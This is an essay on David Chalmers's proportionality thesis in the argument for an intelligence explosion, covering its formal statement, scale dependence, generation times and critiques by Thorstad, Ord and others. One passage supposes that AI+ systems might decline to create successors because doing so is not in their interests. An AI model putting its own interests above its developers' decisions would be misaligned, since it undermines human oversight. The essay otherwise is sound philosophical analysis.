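# Chalmers's proportionality thesis in the argument for an intelligence explosion

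## The argument and the premise it depends on

The proportionality thesis is roughly the claim that a gain in a designer's intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the intelligence of what that designer can build. The philosopher David Chalmers named it in 2010 while reconstructing the argument for an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence in which each generation of AI systems designs a more intelligent one. Without the thesis, or something close to it, the argument supports machines somewhat more intelligent than people, but not vastly more intelligent.

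The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in a passage that Chalmers quotes on the first page of *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good had made much the same point in an IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), where he said that the explosion begins once a machine is good enough at design for people to set it to work on a better one.

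Chalmers argues that a machine more intelligent than people will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than the best that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it is no more intelligent than the best they can design, so its successor can be more intelligent than it is. The same reasoning then applies to the successor.

This yields a sequence of ever more intelligent machines, but it sets no minimum size for the improvements. A sequence can rise forever and still level off. For example, gains of 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and so on never add up to more than 20. Chalmers's version of the argument therefore requires a minimum improvement at every generation, and the proportionality thesis is his reason for thinking that the machines could keep making improvements of that size.

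### Three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of artificial intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

These definitions assume that intelligence can be measured and compared across very different systems. Chalmers grants this at first for simplicity and later tries to do without it. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so the argument doesn't depend on whether the machines are conscious. A machine that does exactly what it did before, only faster, has not become more intelligent in his sense.

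The argument then has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after (the amplification premise).

The argument concludes that there will be AI++ before too long. The conclusion and each premise carry the qualification "absent defeaters". "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious. He thought "within years" was a reasonable reading of "soon after", and noted that some people would expect the last step to take days.

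Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. He divides defeaters into situational ones, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources, and motivational ones, where those who could build the next system do not want to or somebody prevents them. A system that lacks the capacity to build a better one is therefore a counterexample to the argument, not a case of a defeater. If anything that prevented superintelligence counted as a defeater, the conclusion would be close to the tautology that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it. Chalmers admits that the line between defeaters and counterexamples blurs in places, and that resource limits could fall on either side.

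Chalmers offers two main arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it, and a working emulation would be AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

The extension premise depends on the idea of an extendible method, a way of making AI that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation may not be extendible, since a more accurate copy of a brain is still only a copy of that brain. Machine learning probably is, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Chalmers pointed out in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that a small extension is enough, since the premise only requires AI to surpass the most intelligent human. The amplification premise has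 to account for all the progress from there to AI++.

### From AI+ to AI++

Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀. The second label is slightly misleading, because AI₀ may well be human. The difference in intelligence between the two is δ, and one system counts as "significantly" more intelligent than another if it is ahead by at least δ. From then on, AIₙ₊₁ is any system that AIₙ creates and that is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ. The argument runs:

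- (i) If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
- (ii) Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
- (iii) If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be AI++.
- (iv) So if there is AI+, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

Step (i) is true by definition, and step (iii) is close to arithmetic. If AI₀ is at 100 on an imaginary scale and AI₁ is at 110, then δ is 10. If every later generation adds at least 10, the series reaches 200 by AI₁₀ and 1,000 by AI₉₀, and it eventually passes any given level. A critic could still deny that any number of ten-point steps amounts to the difference between a mouse and a human. Chalmers answers this by treating δ as a ratio instead, and setting AI++ at some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as a hundred times.

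That leaves step (ii), which drives the induction. Chalmers derives it from three supporting claims:

- (a) AIₙ₋₁ created AIₙ, and AIₙ is the more intelligent of the two.
- (b) Absent defeaters, AIₙ will use its capacity to create intelligent systems.
- (c) If AIₙ is significantly more intelligent than AIₙ₋₁, then AIₙ can build something significantly more intelligent than the best that AIₙ₋₁ can build.

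With the same numbers, the first step of the induction starts with AI₁ at 110, ahead of AI₀ by δ. By (c), AI₁ can build a system at least 10 points above the best that AI₀ can build. That best is at least 110, because AI₀ built AI₁. AI₁ can therefore build a system at 120 or more, and by (b) it does so unless a defeater prevents it. This system, AI₂, is ahead of AI₁ by at least δ, so (c) applies to it too, and the same reasoning leads to AI₃.

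Chalmers makes (a) and (b) true by definition. Only (c) is a claim about what intelligent systems are like, and the argument for an explosion depends on it. Premise (c) assumes the proportionality thesis, according to which gains in intelligence, or at least gains of some particular kind, "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". This goes further than Good's reasoning, which required only that a more intelligent machine be a better designer, because the machine's advantage as a designer must also grow in proportion to its advantage in intelligence, generation after generation. Chalmers also gives restricted versions of the thesis that need not cover every system or continue forever.

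A 2012 exchange shows how much the argument depends on (c). The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the argument was unsound, because a series of increases, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definitions, under which every step in the series is at least δ. This reply is logically correct, but McDermott's worry can still be raised against (c). Someone who expects shrinking gains should say that at some point AIₙ will be unable to produce anything that qualifies as AIₙ₊₁, which means rejecting (c). Chalmers acknowledged that one could question the premise in this way, but objected that the formal point alone gave no reason to do so.

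At a discussion in Berkeley, Chalmers heard a teacher in the audience parody Good's argument by replacing machines with teachers. Suppose we taught someone to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so this "superteacher" could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one, although the wording is almost exactly Good's. Chalmers thought it unclear that we could train a superteacher. He also doubted that a proportionality thesis holds for teaching, since a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the capacity of the human brain may impose diminishing returns. The two arguments have the same form, so if the machine version is sound and the teaching version is not, the reason must be some fact about designing AI.

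### What the thesis leaves open

A person can accept the proportionality thesis and still doubt that superintelligence will ever exist. The thesis relates a designer's intelligence to the designer's capacity to design, and its truth does not depend on whether anyone ever builds human-level AI. If human thought depends on some nonphysical process that engineers cannot reproduce, which Chalmers considers unlikely but does not rule out, the equivalence premise might be false, but this would not affect the thesis.

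It also doesn't follow that anyone will choose to build a successor. AI₁ might be able to design AI₂ but not want to, or its owners might forbid it. Claim (b) and the phrase "absent defeaters" address this possibility, and neither concerns proportionality.

The thesis also sets no limit on how long each step takes, only on how large it is, so a generation could last an afternoon or a century. Chalmers therefore omits "soon after" from the detailed version of the amplification argument. To restore it, he adds a separate premise that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than the human brain, so that later steps take less time than the step from humans to AI+.

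He also distinguishes the intelligence explosion from what he calls a speed explosion, an idea he credits to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles every two years, and computers take over the research that makes it double, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Either explosion could happen without the other. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the time each generation takes as a separate variable. It shows that if this time stays fixed, capability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large the improvements become. If the time shrinks towards zero fast enough, capability can reach infinity in a finite time even when the improvements are small and dwindling, provided their total grows without limit. Physical limits would stop any real system long before that point, but the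 result shows that assuming large improvements is different from assuming quick ones.

### How Chalmers rated it

In 2010 Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the "most crucial assumption in the argument" and suggested that denying it was perhaps an opponent's most promising line. He listed three ways it could fail: intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. But he judged that the most likely defeaters of an intelligence explosion were motivational. People might decide against building AI+, or governments might try to prevent it. AI+ systems might decline to create successors because they were designed that way, or because they saw that creating successors was not in their interests.

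Chalmers was not confident that any of this would happen. When he discussed government prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not try it, for fear that a foreign power would develop advanced AI first. Like Chalmers, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, one of the article's respondents, called disinclination the most likely defeater, though "not very" likely (*Can Intelligence Explode?*, 2012).

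Chalmers thought that a ban on AI research or a loss of interest was the more probable way for superintelligence not to arrive, but that the proportionality thesis was the most likely place for his reasoning to be wrong. These judgements are consistent because his conclusion includes the words "absent defeaters". A worldwide ban would therefore prevent superintelligence without refuting the argument, whereas the argument would fail if the thesis were false.

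Few of Chalmers's first readers took up the invitation. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries on the article, and in his reply Chalmers counted about seven as wholehearted rejections, only three of which engaged with the argument in detail. Arkady Plotnitsky, from cultural studies, doubted the equivalence premise because brains and evolution may be too complex to reproduce. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued from the theory of computation that a machine with the powers of an ordinary computer can never create a machine with greater powers. Chalmers answered that superintelligence need not require greater powers, because a wide range of intelligence, from mice to Einstein, may fit within those of an ordinary computer. McDermott came closest to addressing the thesis with his shrinking series, but he took the argument to rest on a single method that people could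 extend without limit, which Chalmers had not claimed.

Chalmers expressed "a mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis. He was inclined to think that the success of his arguments "may turn largely" on the thesis and on the structure of intelligence space, meaning the range of possible minds and how a designer can get from one to another. He added that he had no conclusive argument that AI++ was possible.

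Later writers have also focused on the thesis Chalmers singled out. In a summary quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who is sympathetic to the conclusion, identifies the thesis as the assumption behind Chalmers's induction. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the conclusion, makes it a main target in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may approach the human level, but he questions the growth that is supposed to follow. However, the hypothesis he attacks is stronger than Chalmers's conclusion. It is that a sustained period of accelerating growth will quickly make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, whereas Chalmers's conclusion would be true even if AI++ took two or three hundred years of steady progress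 to arrive.

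## What the thesis says exactly, and what follows from it

In his formal version of the proportionality thesis, Chalmers replaces intelligence with any capacity that systems can have more or less of, such as programming ability. A parameter G assigns each system a positive number, and G measures the capacity if systems with more of that capacity always get higher numbers.

A second number, G′(x), stands for the design capacity of a system x. It is the highest value of G that x can build into another system. If x scores 100 and the best system it could build would score 120, then G(x) is 100 and G′(x) is 120. The computer scientist Toby Walsh, quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near*, objects that people who expect a singularity confuse intelligence at a task with the ability to improve that intelligence. Chalmers's notation keeps the two apart, and the thesis is a claim about how they are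 related. For any two systems a and b, if G(a) is greater than G(b), then:

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b)

Chalmers calls this relation strict tracking. If a is 10% ahead of b, the best system that a can build is at least 10% ahead of the best that b can build.

Strict tracking alone does not produce growth. Suppose the best system that anything can build scores 90% as high as its builder. People at 100 could then build a system at 90, which could build one at 81. The ratios match exactly, so the thesis is true, but each generation scores lower than the last. Chalmers therefore adds the starting condition that people must be able to build something that surpasses them, or G′(x) > G(x) where x is us. A capacity that meets both conditions is self-amplifying.

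Growth then follows by the same induction as before, except that AI₀ now stands for people and δ is the ratio of AI₁'s score to theirs, say 1.1. People built AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). By strict tracking, G′(AI₁) is at least 1.1 times G′(AI₀), so AI₁ can build a system with at least 1.1 times its own score, and so on. If there are no defeaters, the score after n generations is at least δⁿ times the score at the start.

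Whether the starting condition holds can depend on what G measures. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) compares machines by the computable ordinals they know, which are numbers that continue the counting sequence past infinity. A machine that designs another presumably knows its successor's code and knows that the successor is truthful about mathematics. It can use this knowledge to find a larger ordinal than any the successor knows, so the successor ranks lower. On this measure, no machine working alone can design a better one, although two machines might do so if they kept parts of the code secret from each other. The result covers only one very specialised kind of knowledge, and doesn't settle whether a programmer can write a program that is better at programming than the programmer is.

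### Ratios and differences

In the earlier example, each generation gained at least 10 points, so δ was a difference rather than a ratio. When Chalmers restated the thesis in 2012, he wrote that an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the systems designed, which fits either reading.

Over many generations the readings give very different results. If a series starts at 100 and each generation multiplies the score by 1.1, the score passes 10,000 at the 49th generation. If each generation adds 10 points instead, the score is 590 after 49 generations and takes 990 generations to reach 10,000.

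In the second series the percentage gains shrink, from 10% to 9.1% to 8.3%, so the thesis is false on the ratio reading. The score still eventually passes every finite level, so unlimited growth does not require the thesis to hold on this reading, though growth may be much slower without it.

### When gains fall slightly short

In Chalmers's example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains total about 21%, so the series levels off not far above human level.

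The thesis fails drastically if each gain is half the last. Smaller failures are easier to study if we assume that the logarithm of each gain is α times the logarithm of the last. A designer that is ahead of its predecessor by a factor of r can then build a system that is ahead of the best system its predecessor could build by a factor of r^α. The thesis holds if α is 1 or more. If α is below 1, the logarithms of the gains form a geometric series with a finite sum, so a sequence of systems that starts with a 10% gain can never exceed 1.1^(1/(1−α)) times its starting level.

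The figures below illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates of how AI will develop.

| α | Second gain | Ceiling (multiple of start) | Generations to a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9% | 1.2 | never |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 2.6 | never |
| 0.97 | 9.7% | 24 | never |
| 0.98 | 9.8% | 117 | 168 |
| 1 | 10% | none | 49 |
| 1.02 | 10.2% | none | 35 |

Given the starting condition and no defeaters, exact proportionality is enough for a hundredfold rise, but it is not necessary. If α is 0.98, the thesis is false and growth has a ceiling, but the series still rises more than a hundredfold. So a critic who shows that gains will shrink must also show that they will shrink fast enough to prevent AI++.

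But small shortfalls matter a great deal. At α = 0.97 the second gain is 9.7% instead of 9.8%, and the series stops at 24 times its starting level instead of 117. Nobody could reliably detect the difference between a 9.7% and a 9.8% gain by comparing two generations of real systems. Ord draws a similar lesson from his models of feedback in AI research. He notes that tiny differences decide the outcome near the border between two kinds of growth, while measurements of intelligence are "rough and noisy".

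### The choice of scale

Whether gains are proportionate also depends on the scale. If three generations of machines score 100, 110 and 121, each generation scores 10% higher than the one before. If each score is replaced with its base-10 logarithm, the same machines score 2, 2.041 and 2.083. Each generation now adds the same amount, so the percentage gain falls from 2.07% to 2.03%. The thesis is therefore true of these machines on the first scale and false on the second.

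Chalmers concedes that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore limits the argument to measures that agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence. The chosen multiple of human intelligence on such a measure, such as a hundred times, must also be something we would call superintelligence.

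Hutter distinguishes numerical intelligence, such as an IQ score, from what we intuitively regard as intelligence. This restriction is needed because the formal thesis is about the numbers, while people care about the conclusion because of the intuitive notion. Intuition probably cannot settle the matter, since people may agree that one system is more intelligent than another and have no idea whether it is 10% or 50% more intelligent. Ord points out that even full agreement on how to rank all AI systems would not determine which numbers to assign to them. The same problem arises for chess ratings, which are logarithms of a more basic measure of playing strength. The ratio version of the thesis is therefore neither true nor false until someone chooses a scale.

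If a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm, so Ord can ask whether growth is unbounded without first choosing between those two scales. Other changes of scale can change the answer. Suppose a system fails at one task in ten, and each generation extends the average run between failures by 10%. After 49 generations it fails at about one task in 1,067, so the average run has grown more than a hundredfold while the success rate has risen only from 90% to 99.9%. Ord uses the same two measures to show that one can rise to infinity while the other only reaches 100%. The proportionality thesis could therefore hold forever on some measure without leading to anything like AI++.

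### Restricted versions

Chalmers accepts that one might reasonably doubt that the thesis holds for all possible systems and "all the way to infinity", but a weaker version is enough for his argument. For example, the thesis might apply only to systems with some property φ, such as a particular kind of architecture. The argument would then require that people can build an AI+ with φ, and that each system in the series can build a better one that also has φ. It would still work if other kinds of systems could not build better ones.

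The thesis can also be limited to one value of δ. Gains of 10% would then have to make further gains of 10% possible, but the thesis would imply nothing about gains of 1% or 50%. Finally, it need only hold for enough generations to reach superintelligence. Chalmers suggests a limit of about 100. If superintelligence requires a hundredfold rise, the number of generations needed is the logarithm of 100 to the base δ. That is 49 for gains of 10% but 463 for gains of 1%, so 100 generations are enough only if each gain is at least about 4.7%.

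Some general objections to endless self-improvement therefore do not apply to the restricted thesis. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a formal result that a system that only modifies itself internally can never rise above its current class of computational power. The survey concludes that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims. Chalmers needs only a long enough run of improvements, and he had already told Bringsjord that superintelligence may not require a higher class of computational power.

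A more relevant worry is that the run might be too short. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a system that becomes a better researcher as it advances, while further advances become harder as it nears the limit of the current research paradigm. Progress amplifies itself as long as the first effect outweighs the second. If the limit is finite and the benefit to research stays bounded, the difficulty eventually outweighs the benefit and the amplification stops, although a major scientific advance could move the limit. If such a run stopped after 20 generations of 10% gains, the result would be less than seven times the starting level, compared with more than a hundred times after 49 generations.

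### Dropping the word "intelligence"

Critics of the argument often deny that a single thing called intelligence applies to both people and machines. Chalmers responds by splitting the role of intelligence between two capacities. G is a self-amplifying capacity, and H is a capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science. Many capacities that matter to us, including those for making peace or being happy, do not themselves help a system build better systems, so they will explode only if they rise along with a capacity that does.

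Chalmers requires only loose tracking between G and H, which is weaker than strict tracking. It means that for any level of H there is some level of G above which every system of the relevant kind has more H than that. In his example, a hundredfold rise in H requires a thousandfold rise in G, which would take 73 generations if G rises 10% in each. Loose tracking also allows H to rise much more slowly relative to G. If H rose by one point for every tenfold rise in G, it would take 2,392 generations to go from 1 to 100.

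If G and H are poorly correlated, G may explode without much effect on anything we care about. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. For example, machines might become extraordinarily good at programming but no better at solving scientific or social problems. Capacities that are correlated in people may not be correlated in machines. Ord gives a reason to expect this. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off on tasks without such a check, even with unlimited computing power.

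Chalmers replies, first, that the correlation need only hold within some type of system that we are able to build. Second, G need not correlate with H itself, as long as it correlates with the capacity to create systems that have H. For example, a brilliant designer that is not happy itself may still be good at creating happy systems, if it chooses to. Chalmers suspects that enough capacities are correlated to make any explosion an interesting one, but he regards the extent of the correlation as an open question.

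It is also unclear what G could be. Chalmers's main candidate is programming ability, but an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, lists "Imagining AI research is just programming" among common mistakes. If designing AI also takes skill in choosing and interpreting experiments, a system that is 10% better at programming may not be able to build a system that is 10% better at programming. Adding those skills to G makes self-amplification more plausible but also makes G look more like general intelligence, which Chalmers was trying to avoid. Hutter says Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" a proper definition of intelligence. That works for stating the argument, but testing the thesis still requires deciding what to measure.

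### How long the generations take

If each step takes a year, the 49 steps to a hundredfold rise take 49 years. If the first step takes a year and each later step is 1.1 times as fast as the one before, the 49 steps take about 11 years. The thesis is true in both cases because it sets no limit on how long a step takes.

Thorstad therefore treats the requirement that improvements come "quickly enough" as a separate condition. He reads Chalmers's model as exponential growth and points out that such growth can be slow, since a thousandfold rise at 2% a year takes almost 350 years. However, exact proportionality gives exponential growth over time only if each generation takes the same amount of time.

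When each step is 1.1 times as fast as the last, infinitely many generations would fit into 11 years. Chalmers describes a more extreme case, in which a speed explosion accompanies 10% gains in intelligence. The first step takes two years and each later step takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into four years. Taken literally, this means the 49th step would last about a fifth of a microsecond.

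Let Tₙ be the time the nth generation takes, and ΔAₙ the amount it adds to capability. By the theorem behind Ord's result on shrinking generation times, capability grows without bound in a finite time if and only if the Tₙ have a finite sum and the ΔAₙ have an infinite sum. If the times have an infinite sum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. If the gains have a finite sum, capability stays below a fixed limit even after infinitely many generations.

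Doing well on one condition cannot make up for failing the other. With α = 0.9 and each step 1.1 times as fast as the last, all the generations finish within 11 years, but capability still stops at 2.6 times its starting level. In one of Ord's examples, generation n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies capability A by 2^A. Capability grows extraordinarily fast, but the times have an infinite sum, so it does not become infinite in finite time. If generation n instead takes 1/n^1.01 units, capability becomes infinite in finite time, even if generation n adds only 1/n.

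Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new technology for printing chips takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. An AI system might rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he expects the gains from that to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

The computational work needed for each improvement cannot keep shrinking forever either. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a test of recursive improvement, in which each system must achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater one with the same resources. If the size of the improvement and the limit on inputs stay fixed, and the first improvement takes 1,000 computing steps, later systems can reduce the work at most 999 times, because each reduction removes at least one whole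 step. A series of 10% gains that each took the same amount of work would fit the proportionality thesis but fail this test.

Training is a practical example of a slow step. In a tentative research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines the effect of having to train every new generation from scratch. In his spreadsheet model, a software-driven explosion takes about three times as long with retraining if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30 days.

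Ord considers it quite plausible that growth settles into an exponential, which happens if generations cannot get shorter than some minimum and each still multiplies capability by the same factor. If the generations in the 11-year example stop getting shorter once they take a month, the hundredfold rise takes about 12 years, and capability continues to roughly triple every year for as long as the 10% gains last. A minimum generation time rules out infinite capability in a finite time, but in this example it delays the hundredfold rise by only about a year.

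## Whether smarter designers build proportionally smarter systems

Chalmers gives only a short positive argument for the proportionality thesis. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence-related capacities to bring so many breakthroughs that the next generation improves by significantly more than 10%. He supports this by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. Chalmers describes the difference in their design capacities as relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs "nothing of importance". If small differences between designers produce large differences between their designs, each gain should lead to another at least as large.

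Chalmers claims only "some plausibility" for the thesis, on an intuitive measure of intelligence. He defends it mostly by replying to what he calls structural obstacles, which are reasons why there might be no interesting capacity that can amplify itself. The obstacles he lists are limits in intelligence space, failure of takeoff and diminishing returns.

### Room above the human level

Chalmers accepts that physics and the principles of computation may limit how intelligent a system can be, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently brought people close to that limit. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a conversation with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he adds that the hundred billion or so human minds so far are "just the tiniest corner" of the space of possible minds. Human minds could occupy a small part of that space and still be near the limit, so his argument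 depends mostly on the point about evolution.

If a series of designers kept to silicon and neural networks, their progress could also stop well below the limits of physics. Ord notes that the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same computing power.

Takeoff would fail if minds above the human level were possible but people could not build one. Chalmers replies that people can probably emulate a brain and then improve on it, and that they seem to be at a takeoff point for capacities such as programming. Narrow successes are weak evidence for this. Chess programs play far better than the people who wrote them, but they don't write better chess programs. Ord's examples are closer to what Chalmers needs, since they include AI systems that found better algorithms for training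 neural networks and helped write code for new AI systems. These systems did part of a designer's work, whereas takeoff requires a machine that surpasses people at all of it.

Designers might also get stuck at a local peak. Possible designs can be pictured as locations in a landscape, with height representing intelligence. A designer who makes only small changes, and keeps only those that help, will stop at the top of the nearest hill, even if there are much higher ones elsewhere. One of Chalmers's two replies is that intelligence space has an enormous number of dimensions, so a design that cannot improve in one direction can probably improve in another. If a design has 1,000 features that vary independently, and each has a 1% chance of offering an improvement, the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 23,000. Real features interact, so this figure only illustrates the reasoning.

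His other reply is that designers can do "hill-leaping", which means noticing a promising region some distance away and going straight to it, without improving at every step on the way. Chalmers concedes that some regions may be out of reach by either leaping or step-by-step improvement, but expects the two together to lead far beyond ordinary human capacities. This is a good answer to the worry that progress will stop at the first peak. It doesn't show that the leaps will be large enough for proportionate gains, because that depends on how much further away a slightly more intelligent designer can spot promising regions.

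### When a method runs out

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), Toby Walsh supports this worry by noting that most AI systems up to then had been easy to improve at first but had later become hard to improve. In a passage quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near*, Yampolskiy predicts the same pattern for self-improving systems, with later improvements being less frequent and less significant.

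These observations mostly concern what happens when researchers keep improving one kind of system. McDermott's objection that no method can be extended without limit also concerns improvements to a single method. Chalmers replied that he didn't expect any single method to lead all the way to AI++. He said more intelligent systems would "come up with new and better methods all the time", so a new method could replace an old one that had reached its limit.

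Chalmers's reply answers McDermott's objection as he stated it, but a version of the objection remains. If each new method is harder to find than the last, or brings a smaller improvement, the gains from a series of methods can level off just as the gains from a single method can. Chalmers assumes that more intelligent systems will find new methods fast enough, which is close to assuming the proportionality thesis.

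Chalmers also has a fallback argument that does not depend on the thesis. Even if gains in intelligence shrink, they could combine with large gains in speed and in the number of systems. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years, and judges that it would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. By his own definition, a system that only becomes faster has not become more intelligent, so he is arguing here that something close to superintelligence could arrive even if the thesis is false.

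### Why design might differ from teaching

Chalmers allowed that a defender of Good's argument could answer the "superteacher" parody by saying that designing AI differs from teaching in the relevant respects, but he didn't develop the reply.

The most important difference is probably that a teacher has to work within the limits of the pupil's brain, while a designer of AI can change the part that imposes the limit, for example by adding memory or replacing the learning algorithm. Engineers can also copy an AI system's software and stored knowledge in full, whereas a pupil needs years to acquire a teacher's knowledge.

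Human abilities rise between generations, but slowly. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in his commentary on Chalmers that IQ scores had been increasing by about three points a decade. Chalmers replied that this would add only about 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but not AI++.

These differences remove one reason to expect diminishing returns from AI design, but they don't show that the returns are proportionate. Some kinds of self-improvement also look more like teaching than design. When an AI system rewrites only the software tools around it, the underlying model limits how much it can improve, much as a pupil's brain limits how much the pupil can learn. The parody therefore counts against an explosion only where the designer cannot change what sets the limit.

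### What the Turing example supports

Thorstad objects that Chalmers's claim about 10% gains merely restates the proportionality thesis, which leaves the comparison with Turing as the only evidence for the thesis. He calls this comparison the observational argument and makes two criticisms of it.

The example concerns a single moment in the history of computing, and a very favourable one, because nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Sceptics can accept that gains were proportionate or better then and still expect them to shrink later.

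Thorstad's objection still applies if Chalmers replies that he doesn't need the thesis to hold forever. On the restricted version of the thesis, 49 generations of 10% gains are enough for a hundredfold rise. The Turing example doesn't establish even that much, because it compares two designers within the human range, and the argument needs dozens of successive designers above that range.

His other criticism is that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. If so, greater intelligence does not reliably make someone a better designer. Chalmers could limit the thesis to a narrower group, such as AI systems with the same architecture and the same training in AI research. That would exclude the counterexamples, but Chalmers could then no longer use Turing as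 evidence for the thesis.

Thorstad also considers repairing the argument by referring only to design capacity. A small difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human would then have led to a large difference in the design capacity of what they built. But he doubts that Turing's systems had any design capacity at all. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) describes one of them, a chess algorithm that looked only two moves ahead. Turing had no computer able to run it, so people worked through it by hand, taking 15 to 30 minutes a move. It could not play a full game or design another program.

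Thorstad adds that the difference in design capacity between Turing and an average human may not have been small. Chalmers's formal definition makes this problem worse because it equates a difference in two people's design capacity with a difference in the best systems they can build, so a small difference in the first cannot lead to a large difference in the second. The example can support the thesis only if it shows that a small difference in intelligence led to a large difference in design capacity, and the existence of more intelligent contemporaries of Turing casts doubt on that claim.

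### How much evidence the thesis needs

Thorstad argues that extraordinary claims, meaning those that are improbable before we look at the evidence for them, require extraordinary evidence. He considers sustained exponential or faster growth in intelligence such a claim, so he thinks its defenders need to do more than show that it is possible and offer a few suggestive considerations.

Thorstad supports this with the history of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model projected that population would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and Thorstad cites a 2019 United Nations projection that population will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Ord cites the same kind of history as an example of very long-lasting acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that population's growth rate had been roughly proportional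 to its size over the last million years. The two uses of the evidence are compatible, because growth can accelerate for a very long time, but we can't infer when it will stop accelerating from a model's good fit to the past.

The amount of evidence needed also depends on the conclusion. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics, Tom Davidson and a co-author distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis and argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. Chalmers's conclusion likewise needs less evidence than the claim of rapid growth that Thorstad attacks. But it still needs some, and a single comparison between Turing and an average human provides very little. The burden-of-proof objection is therefore a good reason not to be confident in the thesis, though it is not evidence that the thesis is false.

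### Computing power and performance

Thorstad's most direct evidence comes from the performance of computers. Thompson and colleagues collected data on five uses of computing and estimated how much performance improved with each tenfold increase in computing power.

| Domain | Gain per tenfold increase in computing power | Variation in performance explained by computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
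| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts | error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit, three days ahead | 73–94%, depending on the forecast |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | drilling success higher by 43 percentage points | 85%, after removing the trend over time |

In each case, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains. Thorstad concludes that intelligence grows less than proportionately with the quantities that have been improving fastest, so exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power. He adds that the number of transistors in the best circuits grew by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, though few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

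The evidence is uneven. Thompson and colleagues read around 200 papers on protein folding but found usable figures on computing power for only five systems. Their oil results come from BP alone, because the data for three other companies were too sparse or unreliable. The BP estimate also relies on a large correction for easy sites running out, which lowered the success rate for a given amount of computing by 14 percentage points a year.

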